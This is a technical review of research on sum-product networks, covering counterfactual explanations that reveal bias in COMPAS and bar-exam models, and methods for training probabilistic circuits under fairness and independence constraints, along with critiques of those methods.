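Papantonis and Belle illustrate the method with individual records and do not compare it with other methods. One decision tree predicts the risk scores of COMPAS, a system that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. The tree gave a low score to a 33-year-old white man with two prior crimes and no juvenile felonies. The smallest change that produced a high score was adding at least one juvenile felony. When Papantonis and Belle kept juvenile felonies at zero, the smallest change was to make him a woman, which they interpret as a sign of bias.

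They found similar evidence in a random forest that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. It predicted that a white man with an admission test score of 34 and a grade average of 3 would pass. Lowering his test score below 19.25 changed the prediction. When the score had to stay above 25, the smallest change that altered the prediction was to make him Black and lower his grade average below 1.95. This kind of explanation is useful for auditing because it can reveal that a model uses race, even if nobody could make the change it describes.

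The only experiment on a Bayesian network classifier tests a different kind of explanation. The classifier predicts a member of Congress's party from 16 votes, and the method looks for the smallest set of votes that guarantees the prediction whatever the other votes are. For one Democrat, it returned four votes. But the method checks only that the prediction stays the same when all the other votes change together. This does not guarantee the prediction, because changing one of those votes alone could switch the predicted party, even if changing a second vote as well would cancel the effect.

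If the constraints exclude impossible inputs, a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to be valid, meaning that the classifier will assign the new input to the desired class. The guarantee does not cover what would happen if someone acted on the explanation. Suppose a classifier predicts lung inflammation when its probability is above 0.5. In the earlier smoking example, inflammation has probability 0.59 for smokers and 0.17 for non-smokers, so changing a smoker's input to non-smoker would change the prediction. That explanation is valid even if inflammation causes smoking and quitting would not improve the person's lungs.

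### Searching for likely explanations

A valid explanation may also describe a very unusual person. Papantonis and Belle acknowledge that their method treats all combinations of features as equally probable, and they leave a probabilistic version to future work. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) presents LiCE, a method that looks for an input that is close to the original, receives a different classification and has a high probability according to an SPN trained on the same data.

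To include the SPN in an optimization problem, Papantonis and Belle work with logarithms, which turn its products into sums. At each sum node, they replace the total with its largest term. The resulting error in the log-likelihood averaged 0.53 or less on each of three data sets, small compared with the differences between methods.

They tested LiCE on neural networks with 500 inputs from each data set. On German credit records, including the SPN in the search improved the average log-likelihood from −43.6 to −28.8 without increasing the average distance from the original input. On a second set of credit data, however, when they required each explanation to be at least as likely as the median training example, the average distance rose from 5.9 to 11.0, and LiCE found an explanation for only 60% of inputs within its two-minute limit.

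These scores come from the same SPN that guided the search, which favours LiCE. On synthetic data with known probabilities, its explanations were about as likely as those of other methods that performed well.

A more likely explanation is more realistic, but acting on it may still not work. Němeček and colleagues distinguish explanations that contrast two inputs from explanations that model the consequences of an action. The second kind requires a causal model.

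## Training a sum-product network under prior constraints

An SPN learned from data does not contain causal knowledge, but its builder may have some to add, or may want the model to meet a condition that the data do not meet. Papantonis and Belle give the example of loan applications. Let Y be the outcome of an application and A the applicant's ethnicity. If past lenders discriminated, a model trained on their decisions will reproduce the gap between the groups. The constraint

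Pr(Y = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | A = 1)

requires the trained model to give both groups the same chance of a loan. Training then has to find the parameters that fit the data best among those that satisfy the constraint.

In an SPN, the network polynomial connects the weights that training adjusts to the probabilities that the constraint restricts. Many other models have no simple expression connecting the two.

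### From a condition to equations

Papantonis and Belle prove three theorems, covering equal conditional probabilities, equal interventional distributions and independence. In each proof, they write every probability in the constraint as a sum of the polynomial's coefficients, multiply out any division, and equate the two sides.

In the smoking example, let p11 be the probability of a smoker with inflammation, p10 a smoker without it, p01 a non-smoker with it and p00 a non-smoker without it. Suppose that we want smokers and non-smokers to have the same rate of inflammation:

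p11 / (p11 + p10) = p01 / (p01 + p00).

Multiplying out gives one equation, and doing the same for the absence of inflammation gives another:

- p11·(p01 + p00) = p01·(p11 + p10)
- p10·(p01 + p00) = p00·(p11 + p10)

With more variables, each p is a sum of coefficients. In Papantonis and Belle's example with three yes-or-no variables and eight coefficients, p11 is the sum of two coefficients, one for each value of the third variable.

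Independence requires the joint probability of each combination of values to equal the product of their separate probabilities. This gives four equations, the first of which is p11 = (p11 + p10)·(p11 + p01).

Papantonis and Belle describe the equations for equal conditionals as linear and those for independence as quadratic, since p11 is multiplied by itself in the equation above. But for two yes-or-no variables, the two constraints are the same condition. Expanding either equation for equal conditionals and cancelling leaves

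p11·p00 = p10·p01,

and so does each of the four independence equations, because the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the left side is 0.122 and the right side 0.017, so the learned model violates the condition.

The redundancy grows with the number of values. If one variable has m values and the other k, Papantonis and Belle count m(k − 1) equations for equal conditionals and mk for independence, but (m − 1)(k − 1) are enough for either. For a loan decision with two outcomes and five ethnic groups, their counts are eight and ten, and four equations are enough.

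### Equal rates and equal decisions

*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019), an earlier paper in Belle's research area, proposed learning an SPN's structure to find which attributes depend strongly on a protected attribute such as ethnicity. The constraint method goes further by changing the model to remove a dependence.

Fairness research usually applies the equal-rates condition to a classifier's predictions. An SPN models all its variables jointly and has no designated prediction, so Papantonis and Belle apply the condition to the outcome Y itself. Equal outcome rates do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every applicant in one group has a 60% chance of a good outcome, while in the other group 60% of applicants are certain to have one and the rest are certain not to. The rates are equal, but a lender who approves everyone with a chance above 50% will approve all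 of the first group and only 60% of the second.

Papantonis and Belle also allow a version that compares applicants who are alike in every other respect, Pr(Y | A = 0, X) = Pr(Y | A = 1, X), where X stands for the remaining variables. This removes direct dependence on ethnicity, but the overall rates can still differ if, for example, income differs between the groups. The modeller has to decide which version counts as fair, since the mathematics does not determine this.

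### Constraints on interventions

The interventional constraint states that setting a variable X to 0 or to 1 has the same effect on all the others. Papantonis and Belle assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the modeller knows the parents of X. Let r be an assignment of the other variables and pa the parents' values in it. Pearl's formula for interventions then turns the constraint into

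Pr(r, X = 0)·Pr(X = 1, pa) = Pr(r, X = 1)·Pr(X = 0, pa).

This must hold for every r, so a model with n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ equations, or 524,288 for twenty variables. Papantonis and Belle do not give this count. Some equations are redundant, but at least half are still needed unless every other variable is a parent of X, in which case the constraint holds automatically.

Dividing both sides by Pr(X = 0, pa)·Pr(X = 1, pa) shows that X must be independent of all the remaining variables given its parents. This is an ordinary conditional independence, and its only causal part is the choice of parents, which the modeller supplies.

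In the smoking example, the effect of the constraint depends on which variables are chosen as parents of smoking. If smoking has no parents, the constraint requires smoking and inflammation to be independent, so training must remove the association between them. If inflammation is a parent of smoking, no variables remain for the constraint to apply to, so every SPN satisfies it and training changes nothing. If a hidden common cause produces the association, smoking may have no effect on inflammation, but the no-parents constraint would still remove a real association from the model.

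When the parents are unknown, Papantonis and Belle suggest approximating them with the Markov blanket of X, which includes X's effects as well as its causes. This defeats the purpose of the constraint, because X is by definition independent of all other variables given its blanket. If smoking causes inflammation, inflammation belongs to smoking's blanket. Using the blanket in place of the parents then gives the answer that would be right if inflammation caused smoking, an inflammation rate of 0.40 for people made to smoke instead of 0.59. The preprint also mentions methods that, under certain assumptions, recover only the parents, which would avoid this error.

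### Equations in a compact network

The theorems in the 2021 article give explicit equations that the parameters must satisfy but do not solve them, although the title refers to "closed-form results", which usually means explicit formulas for a solution. A numerical optimizer must find parameters that satisfy the equations and also fit the data.

The word "linear" is also misleading, because an equation such as p11·p00 = p10·p01 contains products of unknowns. The equation is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each unknown when the others are fixed, and Papantonis uses this more accurate word in his thesis.

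Even then, the unknowns are the coefficients of the written-out polynomial, and a practical SPN does not store those. It stores a smaller set of weights, each of which affects many coefficients. For the smoking example, let w1 and w2 be the weights of the two components, a1 and a2 their probabilities of smoking, and c1 and c2 their probabilities of inflammation. Then

p11 = w1·a1·c1 + w2·a2·c2,

and the other three coefficients also depend on w1 and w2. Substituting all four into the independence condition gives

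w1·w2·(a1 − a2)·(c1 − c2) = 0.

With the example's numbers, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.105. There are three ways to bring it to zero:

- Give one component a weight of zero, which leaves a single group of people.
- Make smoking equally common in both components.
- Make inflammation equally common in both components.

The equation multiplies four factors, and since w2 = 1 − w1, it contains the square of w1. Papantonis and Belle's argument about degree assumes that the two sides of a product share no parameters, which is true of the coefficients but not of these weights. They exclude networks whose builder deliberately made several weights equal, because this would change the degree, but compact factoring has a similar effect.

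The method still works on a compact network. Papantonis and Belle point out that nobody has to write out the polynomial, because one pass through the SPN gives each probability in the constraint. An optimizer needs only those values and their derivatives with respect to the weights.

### Soft constraints

Papantonis and Belle assume that another algorithm has already chosen the SPN's structure, and adjust only its weights. They offer two training procedures. The one for soft constraints adds a penalty to the training objective, so that the model trades some fit for a smaller violation. Each update moves the weights in the direction that increases

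L(w) + λ·C(w),

where L measures the fit to the data, C is the difference between the two sides of the constraint, and λ is a number chosen in advance.

As printed, this does not push C towards zero. In the example, C starts at 0.105. A positive λ rewards a larger C and so strengthens the association between smoking and inflammation. A negative λ rewards a smaller C, but C can fall below zero, meaning that smokers have less inflammation than non-smokers. Some value of λ usually balances the fit and the constraint at exactly C = 0, but the modeller would have to know it beforehand.

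Using all four independence equations makes the problem worse. In a normalized model, the differences between their two sides are 0.105, −0.105, −0.105 and 0.105. If all four equations have the same λ, these differences cancel and the penalty is zero.

Replacing C with its square or absolute value and subtracting the penalty solves both problems. The 2020 preprint gives the derivative that an optimizer needs. With respect to a1, the first component's probability of smoking, it is

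∂C/∂a1 = w1·c1 − w1·Pr(X2) = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

Raising a1 therefore increases the violation, and a squared penalty lowers a1 towards a2, as it should.

Another apparent slip in the printed procedure is that it follows the gradient of each record's probability, whereas maximum-likelihood training would use the gradient of the log-probability. Maximizing the sum of probabilities favors a model that puts all its weight on the most common combination, which in the example is non-smokers without inflammation.

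### Hard constraints

The other procedure takes an ordinary training step and then projects the weights, moving them to the nearest point that satisfies the equations. It repeats these two steps until the weights converge. Papantonis and Belle consider this worth the extra effort because a penalty does not guarantee that the final model meets the constraint.

In the smoking example, the nearest solution sets both components' probabilities of inflammation to 0.40. This makes smoking and inflammation independent while keeping their overall rates at 0.55 and 0.40, and no other independent model fits the data better. The constraint lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.10 per person because it removes an association that the data contain.

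Projection is harder in a large network. A mixture of two models that satisfy the independence constraint can violate it, as in the example, so the set of acceptable models is not convex. An optimizer can therefore settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Papantonis and Belle refer readers to existing projection methods, including one by Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*. In that paper's experiments, the method performed no better than soft constraints. Márquez-Neila and colleagues blamed their decision to limit computation by enforcing a different subset of the constraints at each step.

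Constraints that are linear in the probabilities, such as a fixed overall rate of inflammation, are easier to handle. *CircuitSynth* (2026), which uses circuits to generate synthetic data, treats finding the closest distribution that satisfies them as a convex problem with a single best solution. An independence constraint also becomes linear if one variable's distribution is fixed. For example, if the smoking rate is held at 0.55, the condition is p11 = 0.55·(p11 + p01).

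Ghandi, Quost and de Campos (2024), in *Probabilistic Circuits with Constraints via Convex Optimization*, impose linear constraints exactly on a trained circuit. They adjust only the leaf distributions, not the mixture weights, and try to stay close to the original model. Variables that appear in the same constraint must share a leaf, so in the smoking example each component would need a joint table for smoking and inflammation instead of two separate leaves. The table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no variable, so the method is efficient only when each group of linked constraints involves few variables. Ghandi and colleagues found that constraints could improve models trained on scarce or incomplete data, and could enforce fairness without worsening the fit.

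### From the preprint to the article

Papantonis and Belle extend the method to PSDDs in the 2020 preprint. A PSDD has no compact polynomial like an SPN's, but it computes the necessary probabilities quickly, and these are differentiable functions of its parameters. They conclude that the method works for any differentiable tractable model, and that a PSDD could combine logical rules with probabilistic constraints. In the 2021 article, they drop this extension and list PSDDs as future work. They also leave inequality constraints as an open question, although they had suggested in the preprint that the same strategy would cover them.

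The extension doesn't work for every constraint, because a PSDD's rules can make a constraint impossible to satisfy. In the course example, AI students must take Probability, so taking AI without Probability has probability zero. The two courses can then be independent only if nobody takes AI or everyone takes Probability. A PSDD by definition gives every permitted combination a positive probability, which rules out both cases, so training cannot make the courses independent.

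The article adds the two training procedures, written out step by step, and the equation counts for variables with more than two values. Neither version reports experiments, so neither provides evidence about how well the constraints hold after training, how much they worsen the fit or how long training takes.

### Experiments with domain knowledge

Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* and described Papantonis and Belle's equality constraints as a special case. Their method also allows inequalities, which can express knowledge such as "the risk of gestational diabetes rises with age". The penalty for an equality is the absolute difference between its two sides. The penalty for an inequality is zero when the model satisfies it by a chosen margin, and otherwise grows with the square of the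 shortfall. Training starts from the ordinary maximum-likelihood solution and increases the penalty's weight in stages until the model meets the constraints or training reaches the maximum number of stages.

The tests closest to Papantonis and Belle's proposal used data from four standard Bayesian networks. Karanam and colleagues took two true conditional independences from each network, such as "X is independent of Y given Z", and imposed them on RatSPNs, which are SPNs with a randomly generated structure. Other tests used monotonic relationships, in which one variable raises or lowers the probability of high values of another. The table gives some of the log-likelihoods on test data, where values closer to zero are better:

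| Data set | Knowledge | Data only | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 2 independences | −272.0 | −121.8 |
| Asia | 2 independences | −483.3 | −313.2 |
| Survey | 2 independences | −611.7 | −476.6 |
| Sachs | 2 independences | −1,097.5 | −861.2 |
| Heart disease | 5 monotonic relationships | −931.7 | −739.8 |
| Gestational diabetes | 6 monotonic relationships | −14,573.9 | −7,288.2 |

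The constraints improved the score in every case, and on the four Bayesian networks the remaining violation was below 0.0001. This is good evidence that a penalty can enforce independence in practice. These constraints were true of the process that generated the data, unlike the fairness constraint on the loan model, so they could improve the fit to new data instead of reducing it.

The size of the improvement is less convincing, because the models trained on data alone were poor. The Earthquake network has five yes-or-no variables, and Karanam and colleagues used 100 test records. A model that gave all 32 combinations the same probability would score about −347, not far below the unconstrained RatSPN's −272.

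Insufficient training may be part of the reason. The supplement to the 2024 version of *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* specifies 100 passes through the data with a batch size of 100. Each network supplied 100 training records, so this amounts to 100 weight updates. The constrained model started from that solution and could train for up to ten more stages, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. A comparison with a model trained equally long on data alone would have shown whether it did.

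Karanam and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on points along a three-dimensional spiral. The training data covered one turn, and the test data covered two. They gave the model 100 pairs of points one full turn apart and required both points in each pair to have the same probability density. The RatSPN's score improved from −7.1 to −3.6. The baseline also had the extra points in its training data, so the gain came from how the method used them. In a separate test on images of even digits, performance stayed fairly stable when random data replaced up to 40% of the examples used to express the constraint.

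Their convergence theorem does not cover these experiments because it assumes a selective circuit and a differentiable penalty. RatSPNs are generally not selective, and an absolute value is not differentiable at zero. None of the experiments imposed an interventional constraint either. Even the constraint that risk rises with age only compares conditional probabilities between people of different ages.
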